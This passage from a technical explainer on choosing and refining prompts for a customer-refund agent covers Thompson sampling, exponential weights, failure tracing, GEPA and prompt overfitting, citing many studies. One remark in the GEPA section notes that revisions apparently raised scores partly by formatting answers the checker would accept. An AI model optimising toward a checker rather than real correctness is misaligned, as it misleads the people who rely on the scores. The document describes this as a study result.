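The sixth ticket would go to C with probability 75%, to B with 18% and to A with 7%, which are the chances that each prompt's draw is the highest. These probabilities are based on only five verdicts, so a couple of failures by C would change them a lot. As more verdicts come in, the distributions narrow and the choices become more consistent. If A had resolved 20 of 40 tickets and C 130 of 200, A's draw would beat C's only about 4% of the time.

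The main alternative is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which picks the option with the highest score. An option's score is its average result plus a bonus that shrinks as evidence about that option accumulates. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes the two rules as having similar guarantees, with Thompson sampling often doing better in practice. Thompson sampling is also well suited to cases where verdicts arrive late, because it keeps spreading tickets across prompts in the meantime. UCB makes the same choice until new verdicts arrive, so it could send several days of tickets to one prompt.

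### Exponential weights and importance weighting

Beta counts assume that each prompt's success rate stays the same. Exponential weights is a rule whose guarantee still holds if the rates drift from week to week, as long as the drift doesn't depend on the rule's own choices. Each prompt k has a weight w_k, which starts at 1, and the shop picks prompts with probability proportional to their weights. After each ticket, every weight changes to

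w_k × exp(−η ℓ_k),

where ℓ_k is 1 if prompt k failed and 0 if it succeeded. The learning rate η sets how fast the weights move.

This formula requires a result for every prompt on every ticket, but the shop sees only one prompt's result per ticket, so it can't compare prompts by adding up the failures it sees. Suppose it gives 100 of 1,000 tickets to A, which fails on 50, and 900 to C, which fails on 315. A has fewer failures only because it handled fewer tickets. Importance weighting corrects this by dividing each observed failure by the probability of choosing that prompt. A's 50 failures become 50 / 0.1 = 500 and C's 315 become 315 / 0.9 = 350, which are the failures expected if each prompt had handled all 1,000 tickets.

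In an example with three prompts and η = 0.1, each prompt starts with a probability of one third. The shop draws A, which fails. A's estimated loss is 1 / (1/3) = 3, so its weight falls to exp(−0.3) = 0.74. The probabilities are now 27% for A and 36.5% each for B and C. Next the shop draws B, which also fails. B's estimated loss is 1 / 0.365 = 2.74, so its weight falls to 0.76. The probabilities become 30% each for A and B and 40% for C. If the shop then draws C and it succeeds, the weights and probabilities stay the same, because the estimated loss is zero.

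The estimates are right on average but noisy. A failure by a prompt that gets 2% of the tickets counts as 50 failures, so one unlucky ticket can nearly eliminate that prompt. A small η limits this effect. For 3,000 tickets, a standard formula gives an η of about 0.016, which makes learning slower than in the example.

### Different choices for different tickets

Suppose half the tickets are about late parcels and half about partial refunds. Prompt A resolves 80% of the late-parcel tickets and 20% of the partial-refund tickets, while C resolves 65% of each. A's overall rate is 50%, the worst of the three. Yet using A for late parcels and C for partial refunds would resolve 72.5% of all tickets, compared with 65% for C alone.

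A contextual bandit uses information about each request to make this kind of choice. The simplest version keeps separate Beta counts for each type of ticket, so each count draws on fewer verdicts. LinUCB, the method behind the Yahoo experiment described earlier, represents each request as a list of numbers x and predicts the result of option k as a weighted sum, xᵀθ_k, with weights θ_k learned from past results. It adds a bonus to an option's prediction when the request is unlike those the option has handled before, then picks the option with the highest total.

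One common use is model routing, which means choosing which language model handles each request. Context matters because models have different strengths. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a vision model that is excellent at reading text in images but may fail at spatial reasoning. It also points out that LinUCB's weighted sum can be too simple, especially when the kind of request changes.

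A router that starts with no data has to learn on real customers. *OrcaRouter* (2026) avoids this by first training its router on requests for which every model's result is known. After launch, the router can stay as it is or keep learning from the results of the models it picks. Its reward combines response quality with cost and operational penalties. A shop could do the same by running all its prompts on old tickets and having staff grade the replies, although it still wouldn't know how customers would have reacted to the replies they never received.

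Grading costs money, so the shop may want to grade only some tickets. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, study a router that can get feedback on only m of T requests. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their regret bound is proportional to dT/√m if the feedback covers all K models and to dT√(K/m) if it covers only the chosen one, where d is the number of features that describe a request. Grading four times as many requests therefore halves the bound. With four models, the bound is twice as large when feedback covers only the chosen model as when it covers all four.

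Some organisations, such as a clinic that has to approve every model it uses, want one model for everything. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) treats choosing that model as a separate problem from routing. Its system shows a user two models' responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. It estimates how much the user would value each model and how uncertain each estimate is, then uses a UCB rule to choose which models to compare next. It stops when it reaches a spending limit or a maximum number of rounds. Users don't have to define success in advance, which many find hard.

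### Choosing well from a weak list

A rule can choose almost perfectly from its list and still do badly because the list is poor. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Learning Live?*, separate these effects. In their setting, a configuration combines text, such as a prompt and its examples, with model parameters, either the original weights or an adapter trained in advance. All the candidates exist before the test begins, and the system only learns which to use. The standard of comparison is the best single combination of text and parameters, used from the first round to the last. The extra failures compared with that standard have three parts:

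extra failures = selection regret + restriction + history effect.

Selection regret comes from choosing badly among the available candidates. Restriction is how much worse the best available candidate is than the best combination overall, for example when the operator can change the prompt but not the weights. The history effect arises when earlier choices change later conditions. A coding agent that switches to a new prompt inherits code written under the old one, which may be better or worse than what the new prompt would have produced, so the history effect can be negative, unlike restriction.

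Exponential weights guarantees a selection regret of at most √(T ln K / 2) if the system learns how every candidate would have done in every round, where T is the number of rounds and K the number of candidates. With 24 candidates and 1,000 rounds, that is about 40 extra failures. If the system sees only the result of the candidate it used, and earlier choices have no lasting effect, the bound becomes √(2KT ln K), or about 390. For the shop's three prompts and 3,000 tickets, the two bounds are 41 and 141. These are worst-case limits, and actual losses are usually much smaller. Restriction has no such limit, because a gap between the best candidates adds failures in every round.

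Learning is slower still when earlier choices do affect later rounds. The system has to keep each configuration for a block of rounds so that the effects of the previous one can fade. The bound on selection regret plus the history effect then grows in proportion to T^(2/3) instead of √T, so halving the average excess per round takes about eight times as many rounds instead of four times as many. This bound assumes that the influence of old choices eventually ends.

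Kim and colleagues tested these ideas with the model Qwen3.5-9B on Spider, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. They combined six prompts with four versions of the model (the original and three with adapters) to get 24 candidates. They trained the adapters three times and averaged the results. The table shows the expected number of failures on 1,034 questions when the exponential weights algorithm received every candidate's result after each question.

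| Available candidates | Exponential weights | Random choice | Best on earlier questions, then fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 prompts, original weights | 359.9 | 361.3 | 351.0 |
| 4 parameter settings, basic prompt | 319.4 | 325.4 | 313.7 |
| All 24 combinations | 315.0 | 326.3 | 309.3 |

Choosing among prompts alone gave a selection regret of 8.9 failures, compared with 15.4 for choosing among all the combinations. But it produced about 45 more failures overall, because the best prompt with the original weights failed on 51.3 more questions than the best combination (351 versus about 300).

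The low regret was also easy to achieve. With the original weights, the six prompts' success rates were all between 63.7% and 66.1%, so picking one at random for each question would have had a regret of only 10.3. Low regret therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the rule chose well, since the options may be alike. The results don't show that prompts always matter less than weights, because Kim and colleagues tested only six prompts, which they had written in advance, on one fairly small model.

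In every row, picking the winner on a separate set of earlier questions and keeping it did better than continuing to learn, and it needs no exploration. When exponential weights received only the results of the combinations it used, as it would in the shop, it had 24.3 more failures than the best combination, compared with 26.6 more for picking one combination at random and keeping it. It had learned very little from a thousand verdicts spread over 24 similar candidates. The shop would have a better chance with a short list of clearly different prompts.

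The results also show why tuning one part at a time is risky. With the original weights, a prompt with worked examples did worse than the basic prompt, but with two of the three adapters it did slightly better. An operator who chose the prompt before trying the adapters would have discarded it. In an artificial case with two settings, changing either one alone raised the failure rate from 40% to 60%, while changing both lowered it to zero. Over 100,000 rounds, a rule that drew the two settings together had a regret of about 0.5, compared with about 8,455 for a rule that drew them in turn.

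Kim and colleagues used SParC to measure the history effect, because it has similar questions arranged in conversations, so the model sees its own earlier queries. They compared ordinary exponential weights, which draws a new configuration each round, with a "lazy" version that always keeps its configuration after a success and usually keeps it after a failure. In any round, both versions have the same overall chance of using a given configuration. Over 1,203 turns, the lazy version switched about 12 times, compared with 1,145 for the ordinary one. The number of failures hardly changed, at 492.2 for the lazy version and 489.8 for the ordinary one, with a standard error of 1.6 on the difference.

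In simulations where mixed histories did harm, however, the lazy version had about 149 units of excess loss over 4,096 rounds, compared with 590 for the ordinary version. When mixing helped, the ordinary version did better. The refund agent mostly starts each ticket afresh, so switching prompts between tickets should be fairly safe, but switching in the middle of a customer conversation may not be.

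### Using early hints while waiting for verdicts

A coding agent can take more than 200 turns to finish a task and receive success-or-failure feedback only at the end. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) combines that feedback with a prediction, or hint, at every turn. The system chooses among eight settings for activation steering, a technique that alters the numbers a model computes internally as it runs, rather than among prompts. The weights stay fixed, so the model is still frozen in the sense used here. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an API don't normally provide.

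Before each turn, a formula predicts how well each setting would keep the model's internal activity within a range associated with good behaviour, where the agent neither deliberates too long nor keeps acting needlessly. The system adds these predictions to a running score from earlier tasks and uses the total to choose a setting. When the task ends, it compares the result with the predictions and corrects the running score by the difference, using importance weighting. It can do this only if it used the same setting throughout the task, because otherwise the error could have come from any of the settings used. To make switching less likely, it reuses the same random numbers for every turn of a task.

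The main term of the regret bound shrinks as the hints become more accurate. It is proportional to √(KV), where V is the sum of the hints' squared errors, with more weight on longer tasks. Luan and colleagues tested the system with the model Qwen3.5-27B and two existing steering methods, Cap and Gate. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks.

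| Method | SWE-bench Verified, Cap / Gate | Terminal-Bench 2.0, Cap / Gate |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed setting | 62.0 / 57.0 | 32.6 / 30.3 |
| Bandit using verdicts only | 62.0 / 58.0 | 31.5 / 27.0 |
| Hints and verdicts | 65.0 / 63.0 | 34.8 / 32.6 |

Without steering, the agent solved 55.0% and 28.1%. The bandit that used only verdicts, a version of exponential weights that picked one setting for each task, did no better overall than a fixed setting. Adding hints helped in all four comparisons, but on Terminal-Bench 2.0 the bandit with hints beat a fixed setting by only two tasks. No version used the hints without the verdicts, so it's unclear how much the verdicts contributed. The refund shop could try something similar by using a model judge's immediate score as the hint and correcting it when the ticket's real outcome arrives.

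### Can a language model do the exploring itself?

Language models don't reliably make good choices when they are given a record of what they tried and how each attempt turned out, and asked to choose without an algorithm. In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), GPT-4 explored well on a hard bandit problem with only one of the prompt designs tested, which summarised past results and asked the model to reason step by step. When GPT-4 was given the raw list of results instead, it stopped choosing the best option altogether in some runs.

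Newer models have shown similar behaviour. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds in which to delegate work to one of two other agents. Across 30 runs, most agents settled on one partner, often the worse one, within a few rounds and kept it. A UCB rule mostly chose the better partner on the same problem. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple scripted rules beat language models on several search tasks, because the models often made most of their attempts close to the first decent solution.

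The names of the options can influence a model's choice more than their results do. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three options that always paid about 75, 50 and 25 points. They scored regret from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. With random codes as names, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of about 0.15, the same as UCB. When the worst option was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the task. Gemini's was only 0.17 to 0.27 with these names, but it reached 0.56 when the model had to recommend clothing and the names suggested the wrong garment.

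Warning the models about misleading names and telling them to explore usually helped when the names were misleading, but made results worse when they were accurate. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the exact scores are uncertain. Still, a team that asks a model to choose between "old prompt" and "improved prompt" should probably replace those names with codes.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether models use the rewards at all. Six models saw several earlier attempts at a programming problem, each with a score, and then tried the problem again. The scores were either true, random or reversed. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, true scores beat both the false scores and a fresh attempt in only 14. In 133, seeing earlier attempts helped, but false scores worked at least as well as true ones. The remaining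 213 showed no improvement.

The models seemed to learn mainly by copying. In a closer test, when Qwen3.5-9B was shown ten earlier attempts, 34% of its programs matched one of them, compared with 16% when it hadn't seen them. The share was still about 27% when every attempt was labelled a failure. Reflexion-style written summaries of what had gone wrong didn't lead to copying. Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-sized models retrying the same task, so a larger model with a well-organised record may do better.

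More capable models can read the results and still divide their attempts badly. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a simulated laboratory and 60 noisy measurements. At each step, a model could measure a new candidate or repeat an earlier measurement to check it. Claude Opus 4.7 devoted 75% of its measurements to repeats and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 14%. GPT-6.1 Sol used 44%, close to the 24% to 38% used by two scripted rules without inside information. On the main test, all five models made a worse final choice than both rules, although GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher than the rules on data from a real protein.

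The reasons differed by model. Opus 4.7 and two other models repeated measurements because they ran out of new candidates, and they did so less when the researchers gave them a list of candidates. Giving them an organized summary of their own results made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as a scripted rule but then often relied on a single lucky measurement.

Training can improve these habits. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), small models trained on the outcomes of puzzle games learned to switch more often when switching improved their results and less often when it didn't. This requires updating the model's weights, though, and the result may still not be a proper bandit algorithm. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (2026), Chen, Du and colleagues examined small models trained specifically for bandit problems. Some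 made choices nearly as good as those of Thompson sampling, but those choices also depended on irrelevant details, such as the order of past results. Beta counts don't depend on that order, and for a fixed list of prompts, the shop can keep the counts and make the random draws in a few lines of ordinary code.

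## Tracing a failure to its cause and rewriting the prompt

The shop can use Beta counts to find which of its prompts does best, but to write a better one it has to find out why tickets fail. Suppose a customer orders a coffee grinder on 3 March, receives it late, on 14 March, and asks to return it on 8 April. The shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery and only 25 have passed, but the agent refuses the refund. The transcript has forty steps, and the shop's only feedback is that the customer reopened the ticket.

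Picking out one faulty step from forty takes about 5.3 bits of information (log₂ 40), and a success-or-failure verdict supplies at most one bit. The rest has to come from other runs of the task, a reading of the transcript, or an experiment.

In this transcript, the agent looked up the order at step 4 and received both dates. At step 11 it found a policy page headed "Returns within 30 days". At step 12 it counted 36 days from the order date. It then spent 26 steps looking for an exception before refusing at step 39 and closing the ticket.

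### Comparing successful and failed runs

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) describes a method that reruns a failed task several times. It uses a model to convert each log into a list of agents, actions and resulting states, then looks for actions that occur mostly in failed runs. Programmers use the same idea, called spectrum-based fault localisation, to locate bugs from software test results.

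One measure is the Ochiai score, which *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) adapts to agents. If an action occurs in f of F failed runs and in s successful runs, its score is

f / √(F × (f + s)).

Suppose staff confirm that the customer should have received a refund. The shop reruns the ticket ten times in a sandbox, a copy of its systems where no money moves, and six of the runs end in a refusal.

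| Action | Failed runs (of 6) | Successful runs (of 4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the refund policy | 6 | 4 | 0.77 |
| Counts from the order date | 6 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Refuses the refund | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |

The refusal scores highest, although it is only a result of the miscount. The miscount scores lower because the agent made the same mistake in one successful run and corrected it later. To catch such cases, *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* has a model check whether an action in a successful run introduced an error that the agent then repaired. This is easier than determining what caused a failure.

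This approach assumes that the shop can rerun the task, that some runs succeed, and that the runs contain comparable actions. If all ten runs had miscounted and refused, all three actions would have the same score.

### Asking a model to read the transcript

A model can propose a cause from a single transcript, without any reruns. This works only if the transcript contains the evidence and the model can tell a cause from something that merely happened earlier. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested the approach on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people had marked the agent and step responsible. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

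*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a later method that found the right step 36.2% of the time and recommends keeping people involved in diagnosis. Both figures are from 2025, and newer models may do better. Still, *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution*, from October 2026, describes the task as difficult even for strong models.

A model can easily misdiagnose a failure, because it will usually give a cause when asked for one, and a transcript doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. For the grinder ticket, the model might write that the agent was too strict, that it should have handed the case to a person, or that it counted from the wrong date. All three explanations fit the verdict. Retrying the ticket once is a weak test of any of them, because four of the ten unchanged runs succeeded, so a useless lesson would seem to work about 40% of the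 time.

*MAR* (2025) gives an example from Reflexion, the retry method described earlier. The agent had to write a function named "double_the_difference" that returned the sum of the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, the model concluded, probably because of the function's name, that the function should double the difference between the elements, and it rewrote the whole program to do that.

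*Honest Lying* (2026) attributes such errors to feedback that contains only success or failure. Its agents got stuck on 17% of tasks when they had unit-test results and on 32% to 82% when they were told only whether they had succeeded, though the kinds of task also differed. Making the agent quote the failed step before explaining it stopped it from inventing causes on one type of household task, but didn't help with harder ones. Agents solved more tasks when code extracted the failed steps from the log.

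A useful diagnosis correctly identifies both the step that failed and why it failed. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agents that got both right were better at avoiding the failure later, while getting only the step right was associated with worse avoidance. For example, an agent that knows only that its deadline check at step 12 went wrong might stop checking deadlines altogether.

### Changing one thing and running the task again

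An experiment can distinguish between these explanations. *DoVer* (2025) turns a suspected cause into an edit, applies it at the suspected step and lets the agent continue from there. It then checks whether the task succeeds or at least gets further than before. The shop could restart the grinder ticket just before step 12 and tell the agent, in an added line, that the return window starts on the delivery date.

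Restarting also reruns every later step, and those steps can turn out differently by chance, so the shop should make the same number of reruns without the edit. If six of ten unedited runs refuse the refund and only one of ten edited runs does, the edit probably made the difference. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents software that similarly regenerates one step and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts.

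An edit can also fix a failed ticket without addressing the cause. Telling the agent to approve every polite request would fix the grinder ticket, but the agent would then also pay out on tickets it had been right to refuse. The shop also needs to test the edit on some of those.

The approach assumes that the shop can restore everything as it was at step 12, including stock, payments and what the customer had been told. For tasks that can't be rerun, *CausalFlow* (2026) has a model predict how the edited run would have ended. This takes fewer resources but again relies on a model's judgement of a run that never happened.

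### Turning a diagnosis into an instruction

Once the shop knows the agent counted from the wrong date, it has to decide how general to make the fix. "Approve returns of coffee grinders after 36 days" would fix one ticket but cause errors on others. "Be more flexible about deadlines" is too broad. A better instruction would be: "Count the return window from the delivery date in the order record. If there is no delivery date, check the courier's tracking page before deciding."

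Changing the code might work even better. If the order lookup returned "25 days since delivery", the model wouldn't have to choose a date or do the arithmetic.

*Beyond the Harness* (2026) automates this choice for a system that turns questions into database queries. A model examines each failure and assigns it to exactly one component. For example, if the system found a necessary fact but left it out of a summary, the summarising prompt needs to change. The model reads the individual failures but suggests only general fixes, which keeps details of particular cases out of the prompts. It also receives the correct query for each failure. The refund desk would need a correction from staff to give its model comparable information.

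Some diagnoses are easier to act on than others. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), some of the largest gains on a question-answering task followed diagnoses of concrete errors, such as giving an answer at the wrong level of detail. The paper suggests that fixing complex mathematical errors may take more than a new prompt. The grinder mistake is concrete, so an instruction has a good chance of fixing it.

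Automatic prompt writing predates these methods. *DSPy* (2023) describes a framework in which a developer declares what each model call should receive and return, and a compiler generates prompts and ways of calling the model that improve a chosen metric. Later methods use more information from each run.

### GEPA, step by step

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combine written reflection with evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of candidates and creates new ones by changing old ones. The process starts with a simple set of prompts and divides the training tasks into a learning set and a selection set. It then repeats these steps:

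1. Choose a candidate from the pool and one of its prompts to revise.
2. Run the candidate on a few learning tasks, and record the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
3. Have a model reflect on these records and write a new version of the prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same few tasks, and discard it unless the score improves.
5. If it does improve, run it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

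When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average score on the selection set.

The search can get stuck if it always revises the current best candidate, so GEPA keeps every candidate that has the top score, including ties, on at least one selection task. It then drops any candidate that another matches or beats on every task, with at least one win. It picks which remaining candidate to revise at random, favouring those with the top score on more tasks. Suppose prompt P resolves tickets 1 to 7, Q resolves 5 to 9, and R resolves 1 to 4. GEPA drops R because P resolves the same four tickets and three more. P has the top score on seven tickets and Q on five, so GEPA revises P with probability 7/12 and Q with probability 5/12. Q resolves fewer tickets than P, but it may contain the instruction that P lacks for tickets 8 and 9.

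On four benchmarks with the model Qwen3 8B, this selection rule improved scores by an average of 12.4 points over the original prompts, compared with 6.1 points when always revising the best candidate.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO generates several answers to a question, scores them, and updates the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts (episodes) per benchmark. The table shows the results with Qwen3 8B.

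| Benchmark | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollout budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
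| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored about six points higher than GRPO on average and won on five of the six benchmarks, two of them by less than three points. GRPO won on the sixth, AIME-2025, by six points. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts counts only the 678 that GEPA used before it found its best IFBench prompt. Counting all rollouts, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer than GRPO, most of them to compare candidates.

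GEPA also received more information than GRPO. Its model could read which requirements an answer had broken, while GRPO learned from a score. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well GEPA would do if its model had only the transcripts and success-or-failure verdicts.

The prompts can remain useful after an operator switches models. Prompts that GEPA developed for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed for GPT-4.1 mini itself.

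*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) gives an example of these revisions from a separate run on the MATH-500 problems. The run started from a one-line prompt that scored 85.9% on the selection set. The first revision told the model to put its answer in a box and prefer exact values to decimals, and scored 86.8%. The next added a format for multiple-choice answers and reminders about different areas of maths, and scored 91.9%. Two later proposals failed on their small batches, so GEPA discarded them without a full evaluation. Much of the new text concerned how to present an answer, so the revisions probably raised the score partly by getting the model to write answers in a form the checker would accept.

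### Comparisons, groups and code

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) also uses results to improve text, but it keeps one current best version instead of a pool like GEPA's. A model writes a new version, and an evaluator picks the better of the two and explains why. Whether or not the new version wins, the explanation is added to a history that the model reads before its next attempt.

To compare two prompts, Feedback Descent sorts the tasks by which prompt got them right. A model describes the kinds of task on which the prompts differ, and a statistical check removes descriptions that the results don't support. For the shop, a surviving description might be "prompt B does worse when the order and delivery dates are far apart". On four of GEPA's benchmarks, Feedback Descent averaged 62.4% to GEPA's 61.3% with Qwen3 8B, and 66.6% to GEPA's 67.0% with GPT-4.1 mini. In a separate test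 on designing molecules, telling the model only which candidate was chosen, without the reasons, worked barely better than generating candidates with no feedback.

Training-Free GRPO compares groups of attempts, as GRPO does, but changes text instead of weights. In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, by Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025), an agent tries each maths problem five times. When a problem has both good and bad attempts, a model summarises them, explains why some worked and extracts a short lesson. The model then adds, deletes or rewrites entries in a list of lessons that becomes part of later prompts.

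Using 100 practice problems, this method raised DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus's score from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025 and from 80.0% to 82.7% on AIME 2024. The learning cost about $18. Comparing several attempts at each problem and having the correct answers both seem to have helped. The AIME 2025 score was 69.3% with only one attempt per practice problem, and 68.9% with five attempts but no correct answers to check them against. When the model wrote lessons without practising, the score was 67.3%, slightly below the original.

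Cai and colleagues also report that the smaller model QwQ-32B did slightly worse on web searches with the method, scoring 25.5% instead of 27.5%. They suggest that the method needs a capable model. That may be true, but the test had 51 questions, so the difference is a single question.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) changes the code around the model. This code can control what the system stores, retrieves and shows to the model. A coding agent gets a folder containing the code, scores and full transcripts of every earlier version. It searches the folder, writes new versions and receives their results. One program it produced has a model draft a classification, retrieves past examples that support and contradict the draft, and then has the model classify the input again.

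Access to the raw transcripts made a large difference. In a classification experiment, the best program reached 41.3% when the coding agent saw code and scores, 38.7% when it also saw summaries, and 56.7% when it could read the transcripts. The summaries may have left out details the agent needed. This is another reason for the shop to save complete transcripts.

The log of a search on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows how reasonable diagnoses can fail. The starting program solved 64.4% of the tasks. The coding agent fixed an apparent fault in how the program displayed output, but it also rewrote the prompt, and the score fell to 58.9%. It then tried a different repair with the new prompt and scored 57.8%. The agent noticed that both versions shared the prompt change and suspected that this had lowered the scores. It tested two of the repairs with the original prompt and scored 63.3%,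 which supported its suspicion but was still below the starting score.

Three more plausible repairs also made the results worse. The seventh version left the existing logic alone and only gave the model a list of the available tools and files at the start. It was the best version in the run. Some of the smaller differences may have been noise, since one task is worth 1.1 points.

The final program scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% on the public leaderboard for the hand-built program it started from. The search used the same 89 tasks as the final evaluation, so this is only weak evidence of improvement on new tasks. The classification results are stronger evidence because they come from nine datasets that the search had not used. On those datasets, the chosen program averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the best existing design.

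### What the shop can do with its logs

Most of these methods are designed for developers who can rerun and score tasks whenever they like. If GEPA had to learn from live refund tickets, the smallest budget in the table would take nearly two weeks of traffic and the largest about seven. Waiting for verdicts would take longer still, because each revision depends on the results of earlier ones. If the shop waits 14 days to see whether tickets stay closed, ten revisions in a row will take at least 20 weeks.

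The shop can diagnose problems from its logs without rerunning anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a procedure in which a reader goes through at least 100 transcripts, notes the first thing that went wrong in each, sorts the notes into five to ten themes, and starts with the most frequent theme. If 30 of 100 failed tickets involve dates, the grinder's problem deserves attention. If no other failed ticket does, a new instruction may not be worth the added length.

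Staff can also compare failures with similar tickets that succeeded. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) uses similar successes to identify behaviour that a repair should preserve. In its HotpotQA experiment, one repair raised accuracy on new questions from 51.4% to 60.4%. The shop could compare late-parcel tickets that the agent handled well with those it handled badly. Because the customers and orders would differ, a pattern would suggest a cause but not prove it.

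If the shop recorded the probability of choosing each prompt, it can apply the importance weighting described earlier to its logs to help choose between prompts it has already used. The logs contain no results for instructions the agent has never received. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) addresses the broader problem of learning prompts from such records.

The shop can test a new instruction by replaying old tickets in its sandbox and having staff check the decisions. This would show whether the delivery-date rule stops wrongful refusals, but not how customers would react. Replays can rule out bad prompts quickly, but the shop still needs evidence from live tickets before adopting a new one.

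### How a prompt overfits to a few dozen cases

Staff may have time to grade only a few dozen old tickets, which makes it easy to choose a prompt that works on those tickets but not on later ones. Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts on 30 tickets, and each prompt would really resolve 70% of all tickets. If their results vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 85% on average, 15 points above its true rate.

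Small development sets can also hide real differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores on 120 new examples differed by 8.3 percentage points. Changing the prompt had a limited effect, since every version failed on the same 49 of those 120 examples.

A model that rewrites a prompt repeatedly can also fill it with details of the cases it has seen. *TextReg* (2026) defines prompt distributional overfitting as improvement on the training tasks that comes with a wider performance gap between those tasks and different ones. The prompt often grows longer and collects narrow instructions. It can pass a test on new tickets from the same month and still fail when the mix of customers or products changes.

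In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a coding agent grew from 5 lines to 103 after one phase of learning and 195 after a second. The added text consisted of lessons named after individual tasks, and some details appeared to come directly from those tasks. The researchers linked this to negative transfer, where earlier learning makes later performance worse. Longer prompts also aren't always more useful. *ESPO* (2026) reports similar HotpotQA accuracy from a 1,008-character prompt and a 2,845-character prompt written by GEPA.

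The loss varies a lot. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examined 17 edited prompts and found an average gain of 7.9 points on the examples used for tuning and 5.2 on new ones, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. *MAGE* (2026) reports a much worse result. GEPA's prompts, tuned on 30 examples, scored 34.0% on a test where the original prompt scored 62.4%. The test had only 50 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

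The shop can reduce the risk by removing order numbers, product names and other incidental details from proposed instructions, and by deleting lines that make no difference in replays. It should also set aside some graded tickets that it doesn't use to write prompts or choose between them. Those tickets are useful for only a few checks, because if the shop keeps revising its prompt until the prompt does well on them, they become part of the training set too.

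## Storing lessons from past runs

If the shop puts every lesson into the agent's prompt, the prompt grows long and most of it is irrelevant to the current ticket. With a memory store, the agent would see the grinder lesson only when a customer returns something late.

### Writing, finding and ranking lessons

In the memory system that Tablan and colleagues used, the agent writes lessons only after an episode has ended and its verdict has arrived. It rereads the conversation and records a lesson consisting of a title, a rule, and a question that a future agent might ask when it needs that rule. The software discards anything the agent tries to save during a conversation, so the agent can't store a confident mistake as a lesson before the verdict arrives.

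For the grinder ticket, the question might be "Which date starts the return window?" The rule always pairs a situation with an action in the same form: "WHEN a customer asks to return an item within 30 days of delivery, THEN approve the refund, even if the order is older than that." If a lesson comes from a correction, code rejects it unless it contains the exact product names, amounts and other critical values. When two similar situations call for different actions, the agent can combine them into one rule that says how to tell them apart.

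In later episodes, the agent searches the store by describing the customer's situation. The first message includes a reminder to search before replying and to search again if the request changes. If a lesson contradicts the bank's policy documents, the documents take priority. Many other systems search automatically. They convert each lesson and each new request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and retrieve the lessons whose embeddings are closest to the request's.

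Later success-or-failure verdicts can change how the system ranks stored lessons. After each episode, the agent in the banking experiment rated the lessons it had retrieved. If the episode failed, it had to mark as wrong any lesson that had supported its approach. The system ranks lessons by combining their relevance with a trust score based on these ratings.

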